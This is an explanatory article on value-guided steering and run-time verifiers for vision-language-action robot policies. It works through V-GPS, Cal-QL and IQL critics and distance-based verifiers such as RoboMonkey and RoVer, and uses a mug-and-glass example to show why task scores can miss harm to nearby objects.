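# Value-guided steering and run-time reasoning-action checks for generalist robot policies

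## What is a generalist robot policy, and what would a safety layer add to it?

In robotics, a policy is any rule that maps a situation to an action. A generalist robot policy is a single trained model that controls a robot across many tasks. It takes in camera images and an instruction in ordinary language, such as "put the mug on the shelf", and produces movement commands. Most robots in use today don't have this kind of policy. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) report that around 5 million industrial robots are in use, nearly all of an older type that repeats one job, such as spray-painting cars. They describe the more versatile AI-driven machines as still glitchy.

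The most common design for a generalist policy is the vision-language-action model (VLA). Engineers take a vision-language model, which can already answer questions about pictures, and train it further to output robot actions. Some VLAs, called reasoning VLAs, also generate a short text plan before outputting actions.

Several companies had such models by 2026. Physical Intelligence released π0.7 in April. In July, Google DeepMind announced a VLA that controls entire humanoids, though only early-access partners can use it (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Alibaba is piloting Qwen-RobotManip with selected customers, according to Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*. Nvidia's GR00T models and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 are models of the same kind. Dyna Robotics (2026) claims that robots running its own DYNA-1 model already work in hotels, restaurants and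 laundromats.

These policies still fail often, and retraining one is expensive, so researchers have built methods that leave the policy unchanged and choose or check its actions while the robot runs. Some score several proposed actions and execute the best, some compare the likely result of an action with the robot's stated plan, and some block actions that lead towards failure. Whether any of these counts as a safety layer depends on how the policy produces its actions and how it fails.

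### From demonstrations to movement

Training begins with demonstrations. Typically, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records camera images, joint positions and commands, and someone labels the recording with an instruction. The model then learns to reproduce the recorded commands, which is called imitation learning. *π0.7*, by Ai, Amin and colleagues, describes a version in which training adjusts the model to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, given the recent observations and the instruction.

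That objective includes no measure of success or harm. It treats a command as correct because it was in the recording. π0.7 is a partial exception. Ai and colleagues also train it on failed and clumsy episodes, attach labels for speed, quality and mistakes, and ask for high quality when the robot runs. But a label for a missed grasp doesn't record what else the arm touched.

A VLA usually outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of actions, and the robot usually executes part of it before the policy produces a new one. *ScaleVLA* (2026) uses chunks of 16 steps on one set of simulated tasks and executes eight before replanning. The usual reason for using chunks, given in *Rho* (2026), is that they can reduce compounding error, where each small mistake carries the robot further from the situations it was trained on. But robots often run a chunk open-loop, meaning without correcting it against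 new images, so if a glass starts to tip at the second step, the robot may not respond until the ninth.

The chunk comes from an action head, a smaller network attached to the large vision-language network. In π0.7, the action head has 860 million parameters and the vision-language part has about 4 billion. The head must handle scenes that allow several good movements. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a network that averages them steers into the obstacle.

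Flow matching, the technique behind most current action heads, avoids the averaging by starting from random noise. During training, *ScaleVLA* mixes noise with a demonstrated chunk as (1 − τ) × noise + τ × demonstration, where τ runs from 0 to 1, and the head learns the direction from the noise to the demonstration. When the robot runs, the head has no demonstration, so it starts from fresh noise and follows the learned direction in four steps to produce a chunk. Diffusion heads, an older, related method, also turn noise into actions by repeated denoising.

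This is why the same policy can propose different movements for the same scene. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) notes that when the inputs, the model and the integration procedure are fixed, the initial noise fully determines the chunk. A new draw of noise therefore gives a new chunk, and a computer can generate several candidate chunks before the arm moves.

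Suppose a robot arm must put a mug on a shelf, and a full glass of water stands near the direct line from the mug to the shelf. A short path and a longer one that goes up and around the glass both get the mug there, but the short path knocks the glass over. The demonstrations contain both kinds of movement, with more of the short ones because most of the kitchens where they were recorded had no glass in the way. The policy can produce either path, depending on the noise sampled.

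### States, rewards and values

To prefer one candidate over another, a system needs some measure of how good an action is, and most methods borrow theirs from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems through rewards. The state is the situation at a given moment: here, the positions of the arm, the mug and the glass. (A real robot has only images and joint readings to stand in for it.) The action is the command or chunk that the robot executes. The reward is a number that follows each action, according to a rule that the designer chooses. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The discounted return adds everything up:

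G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on.

A value function estimates this sum in advance. The task value function, written Q(s, a), estimates the discounted reward for the task if the robot takes action a in state s and then continues in some specified way. *Steering Your Generalists* (Nakamoto, Mees and colleagues, 2024) trains such a function and uses it to rank a policy's candidate actions, a method called V-GPS.

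Suppose, for example, that the reward is 1 when the mug comes to rest on the shelf and 0 at every other step, and that γ is 0.98. If the short path, which knocks over the glass, takes 20 steps, its return is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67. If the longer path, which clears the glass, takes 30 steps, its return is about 0.55. Even a perfectly accurate task value function therefore ranks the short path higher, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens to the glass.

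The designer can add a penalty for the spill. If the glass falls at step 10 and the penalty is 0.1, the short path still has the highest score, at about 0.59. With a penalty of 0.5, its score drops to about 0.26 and it is no longer the best choice. The result depends on how large the penalty is relative to that for a few seconds' delay, and somebody has to set it in advance for every object the arm might hit. One alternative is to leave harm out of the sum and use a separate safety value function, which estimates how close to failure the robot will come even if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

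### How generalist policies fail

Nakamoto and colleagues filmed Octo, an earlier open-source generalist policy, failing at tasks on a real robot arm. When asked to put a slippery plastic pepper in a pot, the robot gripped it at a poor point and dropped it on the way. It grasped a soft mushroom without trouble but let go before reaching the target cloth. It held on to a piece of toy sushi for so long that the arm drifted and the sushi fell outside the pot.

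Newer models still make these errors. *VILAS* (2026) describes grippers controlled by π0 and π0.5, two predecessors of π0.7, opening while carrying an object and dropping it. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) attributes failed grasps mostly to misalignments of less than a centimetre or to a slightly wrong roll of the wrist.

In other failures, the robot picks the wrong object. For *How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026), eight robotics experts watched 500 recordings of the policy that won a 2025 challenge in simulated housework. In some recordings, the robot put a chicken on the shoe rack or a shoe in the fridge. A robot can also pick the right object and still fail. In a laboratory task in *Labference* (2026), a system using a GPT model selected the required weight in all ten trials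 but completed the task in eight. In the other two, the weight slipped or fell.

The experts in the housework study found that failed grasps were the most common type of error, but collisions were also frequent and almost always involved something other than the object in hand, such as a table, a container or a coffee machine. *ProgVLA* (2026) reports failures that are closer to the example of the mug and the glass. Of 32 failed trials on a real robot, ten failed because another object, such as a green cup or a pot, blocked the arm's path. Those trials were counted as failures, but if the arm had pushed the green cup aside and carried on to the sink, a success score would not have shown the collision.

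### Finishing the task and avoiding harm

Researchers have begun to measure how often robots succeed in this way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds safety conditions to the scoring of two existing sets of simulated tasks, without changing the tasks themselves. A run is unsafe if, for instance, a contact exceeds 200 newtons, an object unrelated to the task moves more than 5 millimetres, or a carried object tilts more than 15 degrees when the task does not call for tilting. On LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks, fifteen policies each finished more than 90% of their runs, but each was unsafe in 18 to 28% of runs. In a simulated kitchen, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one condition. Two of the kitchen policies had nearly equal shares of safe runs despite very different success rates. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded in 81.9% of runs and was safe in 50.1%,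 while GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 succeeded in 43.1% and was safe in 52.0%.

These figures need careful interpretation. Moving a bystander object by 6 millimetres does not necessarily injure anyone, and simulators compute contact forces imperfectly. In one kitchen task, every successful run of every policy broke a condition, which suggests that the task or the threshold may be at fault. Fan and colleagues did find unsafe successes on a real arm, but only 4 among 26.

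Task success and safety are related. Across all runs, 58% of failures broke a safety condition, compared with 22% of successes, so a method that turns failures into successes may well prevent some harm. But much of that association comes from hard tasks, which lower both scores, and it is considerably weaker among policies tested on the same set of tasks. A higher success rate is therefore poor evidence that a robot has become safer. A better safety score is also poor evidence that a robot has become more capable, since a robot that never moves breaks no safety conditions but completes no tasks.

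Harm also depends on more than the movement itself. *AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026) gives the example of pouring from a kettle, where the tilt and flow are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

### Selecting, overriding and stopping

A method that does not change the policy can intervene in three ways. It can select, by drawing several candidate actions and executing the one with the best score. It can override, by replacing the proposed action with one from another source, such as a command that lifts the arm away from the glass. It can also stop the robot. Selection is a form of steering, which means changing which action a fixed policy executes. Overriding and stopping are forms of veto because they block the proposed action.

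Each of them can help the task or prevent harm. A robot can use a score to choose the grip least likely to slip, which helps the task, or the path that clears the glass, which prevents harm. The mechanism is the same in both cases, which is probably why the two purposes are so easily confused.

Selection works only if the longer path is among the candidates. In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) studied robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings and found that safe alternatives close to the policy's preferred move were rarely available. A guard that intervened on the moves did much better, cutting the number of steps with collisions by 62 to 98% and raising success by 6.9 to 29.3 percentage points. In those tests a collision stopped the robot from moving forward, so avoiding walls also helped it reach its destination. In the mug example, the arm can knock over the glass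 without losing any time, so avoiding the glass doesn't help it complete the task.

Stopping is often the safest choice. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. But stopping may be worse than a careful retreat if the arm is already leaning against the glass or holding a hot drink over someone's lap.

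### What a safety layer would have to do

Here, a safety layer has to limit harm even when the policy is wrong, act quickly enough to do so, and not make the same errors as the policy.

A safety layer must work when the policy is wrong, so reducing the policy's error rate is not enough. Rachman and colleagues note that a robot which acts as intended 99% of the time, and makes 10,000 movements a day, still makes 100 mistakes a day. Halving the error rate is a real improvement, but it leaves 50 mistakes a day. Safety depends on what happens in those 50 cases, and if every candidate action hits the glass, ranking them cannot prevent a collision. Barez argues for protections that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter and a physical emergency brake.

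A safety layer has to work quickly. Hsieh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured how long a simulated robot waits for each decision. The median wait was 681 milliseconds with the policy alone and 718 with a small verifier, a model that scores candidate actions. With GPT-6 as the judge, the wait was 7.4 seconds, and with GPT-5 it was nearly 28 seconds, including network delays. Fan and colleagues found that excessive forces typically last for a single control step on tabletop tasks and 200 milliseconds or less on kitchen tasks, with little build-up beforehand. A check that waits for the force to rise will usually be too late, so the safety layer has to predict the contact, preferably before the action chunk begins.

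A verifier can also make the same errors as the policy it checks. The small verifier of Hsieh and colleagues is fast partly because it reuses image features from the policy's own vision network. This is a sensible design for raising success, but if the network fails to register a transparent glass, the verifier is likely to miss it too. Even separate networks can miss the same things if they learned from the same demonstrations and then face a distribution shift, meaning that the situations met in use differ from those in the training data. Pham offers some evidence for using information from outside the policy, since measurements of depth and of the robot's recent movement predicted collisions better than signals taken from the policy.

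This kind of independence is a matter of degree, so developers usually combine several imperfect protections. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a complete barrier. Combining them helps only if they fail in different situations. The company states that the feature that stops its robots when a person enters their working area is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

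## How does a learned value function choose among a policy's actions?

Value-Guided Policy Steering (V-GPS), which Nakamoto and colleagues built around a task value function, is one of the simplest selection methods, and several later papers use it as a baseline. It doesn't need the policy's weights, so it could steer a model that a company offers only through an online interface.

The value function, or critic, is a network with 25.6 million parameters, while OpenVLA, the largest policy in the tests, has 7 billion. Running the critic therefore takes little compute. Training it is harder because the available recordings show what people did with the robot but not how good each movement was.

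### Turning recordings into scores

The training data came from two public collections. Bridge V2 holds 45,000 demonstrations in 24 environments on the WidowX, a small robot arm. Fractal holds 130,000 episodes of more than 700 tasks on a Google robot. Each recording has a written instruction but no rewards, so Nakamoto and colleagues assigned a reward of 0 to the last three steps of every recording and −1 to every earlier step.

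This rule assumes that every recording ends in success and ignores everything that happened before the end. If a person knocked over a glass and then put the mug on the shelf, the recording gets the same pattern of rewards as one in which the person was careful.

Since each step before the end costs 1, the value of an action is a discounted count of the steps left. If an action leaves n such steps, counting the action itself, then

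Q = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹) = −(1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

V-GPS uses a discount factor γ of 0.98. An action 10 steps from success therefore has a value of −(1 − 0.98¹⁰)/0.02, or about −9.15, and an action 11 steps from success has a value of about −9.96. If the robot never succeeds, the value is −50, the lowest possible.

The critic learns these values using the rule that an action's value equals its reward plus the discounted value of the next action. For the action 11 steps away, −1 + 0.98 × (−9.15) again gives about −9.96. Training adjusts the network until its scores roughly satisfy this rule, so information about success spreads backwards from the last three steps. The critic can also combine recordings. If one person began a task quickly and another finished it quickly, it can learn that a single attempt could do both, even though no recording shows both.

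This is offline reinforcement learning: the system learns from stored data and never tries an action itself. Its main weakness is overestimation. Suppose the network overestimates an odd gripper movement, giving it a value of −2. No recording shows what that movement leads to, so nothing corrects the value, and the relation between steps passes the error back to earlier actions. A method that looks for the highest value is then likely to select the overestimated movement.

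### The Cal-QL objective

To limit such errors, V-GPS uses calibrated Q-learning, which Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues introduced in *Cal-QL* (2023). Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

J = α × (E[max(Q(s, b), Qref(s, b))] − E[Q(s, a)]) + ½ × E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here s is the state, a is the recorded action, and b is an action from an actor, a small policy trained alongside the critic. E is an average over the data, and every Q also depends on the instruction. The weight α is 5 in V-GPS.

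The squared term at the end enforces the relation between neighbouring steps. Its target, y, is the reward plus 0.98 times the value of the next action, as estimated by a slowly updated copy of the critic. Without the copy, the target would change every time the network was updated.

The term in brackets makes the critic pessimistic about actions that are not in the recorded data. Its first average lowers the scores of the actor's actions, and its second, which has a minus sign, raises the scores of the actions that people took. An unrecorded action can still score well, but only if the squared term pushes its score up more strongly than the bracketed term pushes it down.

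Qref, the value of a reference policy, sets a floor for that push. The reference policy is usually the behaviour that produced the recordings. If that behaviour has a value of −12 from the present state, training can push an untested action's score down from −8 to −12. Below −12, the maximum equals Qref whatever the critic's score is, so the push stops.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues added the floor to fix a problem that arose when robots practised after training with an earlier algorithm, CQL. CQL had no floor, and its critic's scores were far below the true returns. When a robot started to practise, poor new actions earned higher returns than the critic had estimated for good ones, and the robot unlearned what it knew. V-GPS doesn't have this problem because it involves no practice, and a critic whose scores were all too low by the same amount would make the same choices. Nakamoto and colleagues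 give other reasons for using the algorithm with the floor. V-GPS re-ranks the policy's actions only once, so the critic should already reflect the best behaviour that the data support, beyond what the average demonstrator achieved. The critic must also cope with unfamiliar actions, because it serves several policies.

### Implicit Q-learning as an alternative

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduced implicit Q-learning (IQL), which deals with overestimation by never using the score of an unrecorded action during training. IQL adds a second network, W(s), which estimates how well the robot can do from a state. This network learns from d = Q(s, a) − W(s), the gap between a recorded action's value and the state's estimate. In V-GPS, the loss is 0.7d² when d is positive and 0.3d² when it is negative, so W settles above the average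 value of the recorded actions.

If people took two actions equally often, one worth −9 and the other −13, the average would be −11, but the lopsided loss gives an estimate of −10.2. As the weight rises from 0.7 towards 1, the estimate approaches −9, the value of the best recorded action. The critic then learns to predict the reward plus 0.98 times W for the next state.

Kostrikov and colleagues use two networks to avoid overrating actions that succeeded by luck. If they applied the lopsided loss directly to outcomes, an action that usually failed but once happened to end well would score too high. The critic's loss is an ordinary squared error, which averages over chance differences in outcomes.

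IQL avoids unfamiliar actions in training but doesn't lower their scores. A critic that ranks another policy's candidates has to score unfamiliar actions too. This may be why Cal-QL worked better than IQL with large numbers of candidates in the V-GPS tests.

### From scores to a choice

When the robot runs, the policy samples K candidate actions for the current image and instruction. Each is a list of seven numbers for how the hand should move and turn and whether the gripper should open or close. The critic processes the image and instruction first and adds the action only near the end, in two small layers, so scoring many actions for one image takes little extra computation.

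V-GPS can select greedily, which means executing the candidate with the highest score. It can also draw from a softmax distribution, which gives candidate i the probability

P(i) = exp(Qᵢ/β) / [exp(Q₁/β) + … + exp(Q_K/β)]

The temperature β controls how much a difference in scores matters. For two candidates with values of −9.15 and −9.96, the softmax picks the better one about 69% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time at β = 0.1. The choice becomes greedy as β approaches 0 and nearly random when β is very large, which leaves the policy's action distribution largely unchanged.

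The policy's preferences still matter at β = 1, because it proposes some actions more often than others. If 45 of 50 candidates have a value of −9.96 and the other five have a value of −9.15, the softmax picks one of the five about 20% of the time, twice their share of the candidates. Greedy selection always picks one of the five. Nakamoto and colleagues used 50 candidates and greedy selection in their tests on a real robot.

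The robot executes the selected action, takes a new image and repeats the procedure. This lets V-GPS correct the badly timed releases that Octo makes on its own. While the arm carries a mushroom towards a cloth, some candidate actions open the gripper and others keep it closed. The critic scored keeping it closed higher until the mushroom was over the cloth. Nakamoto and colleagues describe another task in which the critic scored opening the gripper higher once the toy sushi was over the pot.

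### Why the score does not protect the glass

In the example of the mug and the glass, V-GPS's rewards rank the two paths as before. The short path, at 20 steps, has a value of about −16.6, and the longer one, at 30 steps, has a value of about −22.7. Neither value includes a term for the broken glass.

V-GPS scores single movements, so the robot chooses between the paths over many steps. A first movement upwards, away from the glass, scores only slightly lower, because its value is based on the arm then continuing in the best way the critic has learned, which includes coming back down to the short path. If the upward movement puts the arm two steps behind, its value is about −17.9. With one candidate of each kind and β = 1, the robot moves straight ahead 79% of the time. It faces a similar choice at the next step, so it clears the glass only if it draws the less likely movement several times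 in a row. Under greedy selection, the arm moves straight ahead whenever the policy proposes it.

The policy alone would sometimes have taken the longer path because some of its demonstrations did. An accurate task critic removes much of that variety. In this example, V-GPS makes the robot faster but also makes a spill more likely, and a more accurate critic would increase that risk further.

The critic may learn some caution indirectly. If people in the recordings usually steered around glasses, Cal-QL raises the scores of those movements. But that depends on having enough recordings with glasses in the way, and the time penalty lowers the score of a detour that takes longer. A collision also lowers the score if it delays the task, as when the arm gets stuck against a wall, but knocking over a glass doesn't slow the arm, so it brings no such penalty.

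V-GPS also cannot refuse to act, even when all 50 candidate actions would hit the glass. Nakamoto and colleagues measured success rates but not spills or damage, so their experiments are evidence only about task performance.

A selection method can score harm separately from progress. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a verifier predicts the movement that would follow from each candidate, gives it a safety score between −1 and 0 and a progress score between −1 and 1, and averages the two. Suppose the short path scores 0.3 for progress and −1 for safety, while the longer path scores 0.2 for progress and 0 for safety. Their averages are −0.35 and 0.10, so the method chooses the longer path. This works only if the verifier predicts the collision and the designer gives safety enough weight.

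### The test on a real robot

Nakamoto and colleagues tested V-GPS on a WidowX arm with one policy, Octo-small-1.5, a version of Octo with 27 million parameters. They ran six tasks in three scenes, with 20 trials per task for each method, and varied the positions of the objects between trials.

| Task | Successes in 20, policy alone | Successes in 20, with V-GPS |
|---|---|---|
| Green pepper in pot | 3 | 7 |
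| Sweet potato on cloth | 6 | 7 |
| Mushroom on cloth | 7 | 14 |
| Mushroom in pot | 6 | 11 |
| Sushi in pot | 2 | 6 |
| Spoon in pot | 5 | 8 |
| Total of 120 | 29 | 53 |

The paper's headline improvement of 82% is relative, since 53 successes are about 1.8 times 29. In absolute terms, the success rate rose 20 percentage points, from 24% to 44%. A rough 95% interval calculated from these counts runs from 8 to 32 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the true gain could be much smaller or larger than 20 points.

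The results for single tasks are much less certain. On the sweet potato task, for example, the gain was one extra success. In the pepper and sweet potato tasks, which used a tabletop from the training data, successes rose from 9 to 14 out of 40. For the two mushroom tasks, the researchers lowered the table by an inch, and successes rose from 13 to 25. In the sushi and spoon tasks, which used an unfamiliar tabletop, they rose from 7 to 14. V-GPS therefore still helped after modest changes of scene, although the robot failed in 67 of its 120 trials with it.

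### Simulation results for five policies

The researchers also used SIMPLER, a simulator built to reproduce tests of real robots. They ran four tasks on a simulated WidowX and two on a simulated Google robot. The same critic steered OpenVLA, three versions of Octo, and RT-1-X, an older model with 35 million parameters. They repeated the tests with a critic trained by IQL. The table gives the average success rates over the six tasks.

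| Policy | Alone | With Cal-QL critic | With IQL critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Octo-small | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| Octo-base | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| Octo-small-1.5 | 2% | 18% | 14% |
| RT-1-X | 12% | 14% | 15% |
| OpenVLA | 24% | 27% | 31% |

All five averages rose, but of the 30 combinations of policy and task with the Cal-QL critic, 20 improved, five stayed the same and five got worse. The success rate for putting a spoon on a towel fell from 52% to 46% for Octo-small and from 25% to 21% for Octo-base. Octo-base's success rate for picking up a can also fell, from 29% to 24%. The other two declines, for RT-1-X and OpenVLA, were two points each.

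Much of the improvement came from one task, putting an eggplant in a basket, where Octo-small's success rate rose from 49% to 84%. Its average over the other five tasks rose by only about one point. The eggplant is slippery, and a wall stands between the sink and the basket, so a careless movement is likely to hit the wall and fail. A task critic can learn to avoid such collisions because they interfere with the task.

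Octo-small-1.5 shows the largest gain, from a very low 2% to 18%. The older Octo-small did far better in the same simulator, and Nakamoto and colleagues describe the newer version's performance as surprisingly poor. Octo-small-1.5 was also the only policy they steered on the real arm. A critic has more to correct in a policy that often makes gross errors, so the real-robot result may not carry over to a stronger policy.

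The choice of settings also favors V-GPS. Its reported result for each policy is the best of six combinations of candidate count (10 or 50) and temperature (0, 0.1 or 1), while the result for the policy alone was not selected this way. This matters little for Octo-small, whose results rest on 300 trials per task. OpenVLA was slower to run and got only 50 trials per task. It succeeded in 72 of 300 trials alone and 82 of 300 with V-GPS. That is a gain of about three percentage points, but the best of six separate runs would beat the average run by about two points through luck, even if none of the settings had any effect.

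### What produced the improvement

To test whether sampling many actions could improve success without the critic, Nakamoto and colleagues chose at random among Octo-small's candidates. On the eggplant task, success stayed at 49%, compared with 84% when the critic chose. They then kept the critic and replaced the policy with one that proposed random actions. Success fell to zero because the critic had no good actions to choose from.

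Offline reinforcement learning already trains an actor alongside the critic, but the actors trained with Cal-QL and IQL failed every trial on the two tasks in the comparison, usually because they kept the gripper open. The researchers attribute this to the actors' bell-shaped distribution of actions, which fits a gripper badly because almost all recorded commands are either fully open or fully closed. Octo's diffusion head can represent both, so V-GPS uses a separate policy to propose realistic movements and the critic to rank them.

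The comparison with retraining is less convincing. Fine-tuning Octo-small on Bridge V2 lowered its average on the four WidowX tasks from 30% to 22%, while V-GPS raised it to 38%. But Octo had already trained on Bridge V2, so imitating the same recordings again gave it little new to learn. A fairer comparison would be fine-tuning on new demonstrations from the test scenes or with rewards. V-GPS would still need much less compute than retraining a large policy.

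The critic doesn't seem to need all the available data. On the eggplant task, the policy succeeded 59% of the time with an IQL critic trained on either half or all of Bridge V2. It succeeded 55% of the time with a critic trained on a tenth of the data, and 49% without a critic.

The critic has its own vision network, but the recordings it learned from were also in the policies' training data, so it is only partly independent of the policies.

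### Speed and stated limits

Octo-small alone took 0.075 seconds per decision on the computer used for the real-robot tests. With V-GPS, each decision took 0.096 seconds for 10 candidates, 0.120 for 50 and 0.160 for 100. The WidowX arm takes a new command every 0.2 seconds, so even 100 candidates fit within that interval.

These times are possible only if the policy can produce many candidates in parallel. The version of OpenVLA in the tests couldn't, so the researchers had to run the whole 7-billion-parameter model once per candidate. For such a policy, sampling accounts for most of the extra computation, and the critic adds very little. Nakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that the added computation might rule out V-GPS for tasks that need very frequent decisions.

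They name two other limits. The policy must sample its actions at random, because a policy that always produces the same action in a given situation leaves the critic nothing to choose from. The critic was also trained on data from only two kinds of robot, which limits its ability to handle new objects and unfamiliar instructions.

### Later tests on newer policies

Other groups have since run V-GPS and mostly found no benefit. Kwok, Agia and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMonkey*, paired it with OpenVLA and got worse results in SIMPLER than with OpenVLA alone. On a real WidowX arm, in tasks with unfamiliar objects or instructions, such as lifting a hammer into a basket, OpenVLA succeeded in 14 of 40 trials (35%) and V-GPS in 12 of 40 (30%). The two-trial difference is far too small to show that V-GPS does harm, but it fits the limit on new objects and instructions that the method's designers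 had stated.

In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested it on SIMPLER's four WidowX tasks, with eight candidates and 50 trials per task. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 37.0% to 36.0%. The average for π0-FAST, a π0 variant much stronger than Octo, fell from 57.0% to 53.5%, and its largest drop was in stacking cubes, from 28% to 18%. With 200 trials per method, chance could explain both declines in the average. A true gain of a few points is also possible, but a gain of 20 points is very unlikely.

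Both groups were promoting their own verifiers, so they had less reason than V-GPS's designers to find its best settings. Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of candidates, which is fairer than tuning only one method but may not suit V-GPS. OpenVLA, the baseline, succeeded in 37% of trials on these four tasks in their tests but in only 5% in the original V-GPS paper. The original paper used an early release of OpenVLA, so V-GPS was in effect steering a different policy in each paper.

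Zhao and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the weak results. Candidates that look almost the same can have different outcomes, because a small shift in position decides whether the gripper closes around a cube or pushes it away. V-GPS's critic works from an ordinary camera image without depth measurements, so it may not be able to tell such candidates apart. With Octo, the choice was often easier, such as preferring a closed gripper to an open one halfway to the cloth. If a stronger policy already gets that right, the remaining candidates differ only slightly, and the critic may rank them little better than chance.

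Later researchers have kept sampling and scoring actions but used different scorers. *Do What You Say* (2025) proposes a method that checks action chunks against a written plan, and compares it with a version of V-GPS for π0 that ranks ten whole chunks. In *DiVeR* (2026), a different verifier chose among 32 candidates and raised π0's success on a set of long simulated tasks by 5.8 points. Selection can therefore still help newer policies, but the evidence that V-GPS's critic helps them is weak.

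## What other judges can score an action or shape it while it is generated?

V-GPS has had little success with newer policies, but the problem may be its critic. Researchers have since tried other judges. Some are trained on a candidate action's distance from a demonstrated movement, some on the success or failure of earlier runs, and a few need no training on robot data. Other methods change the action while the policy is still generating it, so the robot can make a movement that was never among the policy's own candidates.

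### Distance to a demonstrated action

Kwok and colleagues trained RoboMonkey's verifier on the Bridge V2 recordings without assigning any rewards. For each recorded moment, a policy proposes many actions, and clustering reduces them to a few that clearly differ. A program then compares these in pairs and labels the one closer to the person's movement as better. It measures closeness by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the numbers in two actions. This produced 20 million labelled pairs without human judgement.

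The verifier is LLaVA-7B, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single score R. Training reduces this loss:

L = −log σ(R(better) − R(worse) − α(Δ − Δ̂)²)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Without the α term, this is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons. Under that model, an action that scores 2 higher than another has an 88% chance of being the better one. Δ is the difference between the two actions' RMSEs, Δ̂ is the difference between their scores, and α sets how strongly these two differences should match. The score therefore estimates how close an action is to what a demonstrator would have done, whereas V-GPS's score estimates how soon the task will be finished.

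RoboMonkey also has a fast way to produce candidates. It samples a few actions from the policy and chooses the gripper command by majority vote. It then fits a Gaussian (bell curve) to the six numbers for movement and rotation, and draws new candidates from it. Generating and scoring 16 candidates this way took about 650 milliseconds on a data-centre GPU, 41% less than sampling all of them from the policy, but that still allows only about 1.5 decisions per second.

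In SIMPLER, RoboMonkey raised OpenVLA's average success on four WidowX tasks by nine points, to 47.5%. The largest gain, 19 points, was on the eggplant task, where OpenVLA often hit the wall beside the basket. On a real arm with unfamiliar objects and instructions, the number of successful trials rose from 14 to 24 out of 40. A rough 95% interval for that 25-point gain is 4 to 46 points.

The paper also measured how much closer to the demonstrated action a robot could get with more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, the best one had an RMSE 59% lower than OpenVLA's usual action. Even a set of a little over 100 random actions contained one closer than OpenVLA's single best guess. But the researchers found these actions by comparing them with the demonstrated one, which a working robot doesn't have, so it still needs a verifier to recognise good candidates.

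In *RoVer*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2025) use the same kind of label with a much smaller network, training only 40 million of its 0.2 billion parameters. They call the network a process reward model, a term from language-model research for a model that scores each step of a solution. RoVer's score again reflects distance to the demonstrated action, although the name suggests a measure of progress through the task.

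RoVer also predicts the direction in which to correct an action. It trains on demonstrated actions with added noise, learning which direction leads back to the original. When the robot runs, RoVer takes the policy's actions, creates more candidates in the predicted direction and scores them all. With two of the three policies tested, this worked better than creating the extra candidates with random noise, given the same total number of candidates.

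The third policy, MoDE, outputs actions in chunks, while RoVer scores single steps. Dai and colleagues therefore scored only the first action of each chunk and executed the rest without scoring them, and the gains from guided candidates became erratic.

The simulated test, CALVIN, gives a robot five instructions in a row in an environment absent from its training data. RoVer raised the average number completed from 3.19 to 3.33 for a policy called GR-1, from 3.61 to 3.84 for Dita and from 4.01 to 4.12 for MoDE. These are RoVer's best results with each policy, so they are somewhat optimistic. On a real arm controlled by Diffusion Policy, a smaller specialist model, RoVer raised successes from 51 to 62 of 70 trials. Most of that gain came from trials with objects in unfamiliar positions, where successes rose from 14 to 22 of 30.

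VeriSpace, by Zhao and colleagues, is a third verifier with distance labels, but it uses more information about the scene. It receives a depth measurement for each point in the camera image and uses these to compute where surfaces lie in space. It also learns to reason in text before scoring an action, considering where the gripper and objects are and whether the action would bring the scene closer to the goal. With eight candidate actions, it raised OpenVLA's average success rate on the four WidowX tasks from 37% to 55%. On a real Franka arm, it raised π0-FAST's successes from 172 to 217 of 300 trials over six tasks.

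### Is the nearest action the better one?

All three verifiers assume that an action is better the closer it is to the demonstrated one. This is often reasonable for a grasp, since an error of less than a centimetre can make the fingers miss and a larger error is usually worse. Labels based on distance from the demonstration also have an advantage over V-GPS's rewards. If the demonstrator took a detour around a glass, these labels favour the detour, whereas V-GPS penalises it for taking longer.

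But equal distances can have very different consequences. Suppose the demonstrator carried the mug 1 centimetre above the rim of the glass. A candidate that passes 2 centimetres higher is safe, but one that passes 1.5 centimetres lower hits the glass. The lower path is closer to the demonstration, so the program labels it as better.

The labels also work badly when there are several good ways to move. Suppose again that half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, and that the candidates move the hand 1 centimetre left, 1 centimetre right or straight on. If the demonstrator went left, the straight movement is 1 centimetre away from the demonstration and the right-hand movement is 2 centimetres away, so the program ranks heading for the obstacle above a good detour. Over both groups of demonstrators, the straight movement wins half its comparisons with either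 detour, so the labels give no basis for training the verifier to score it lower.

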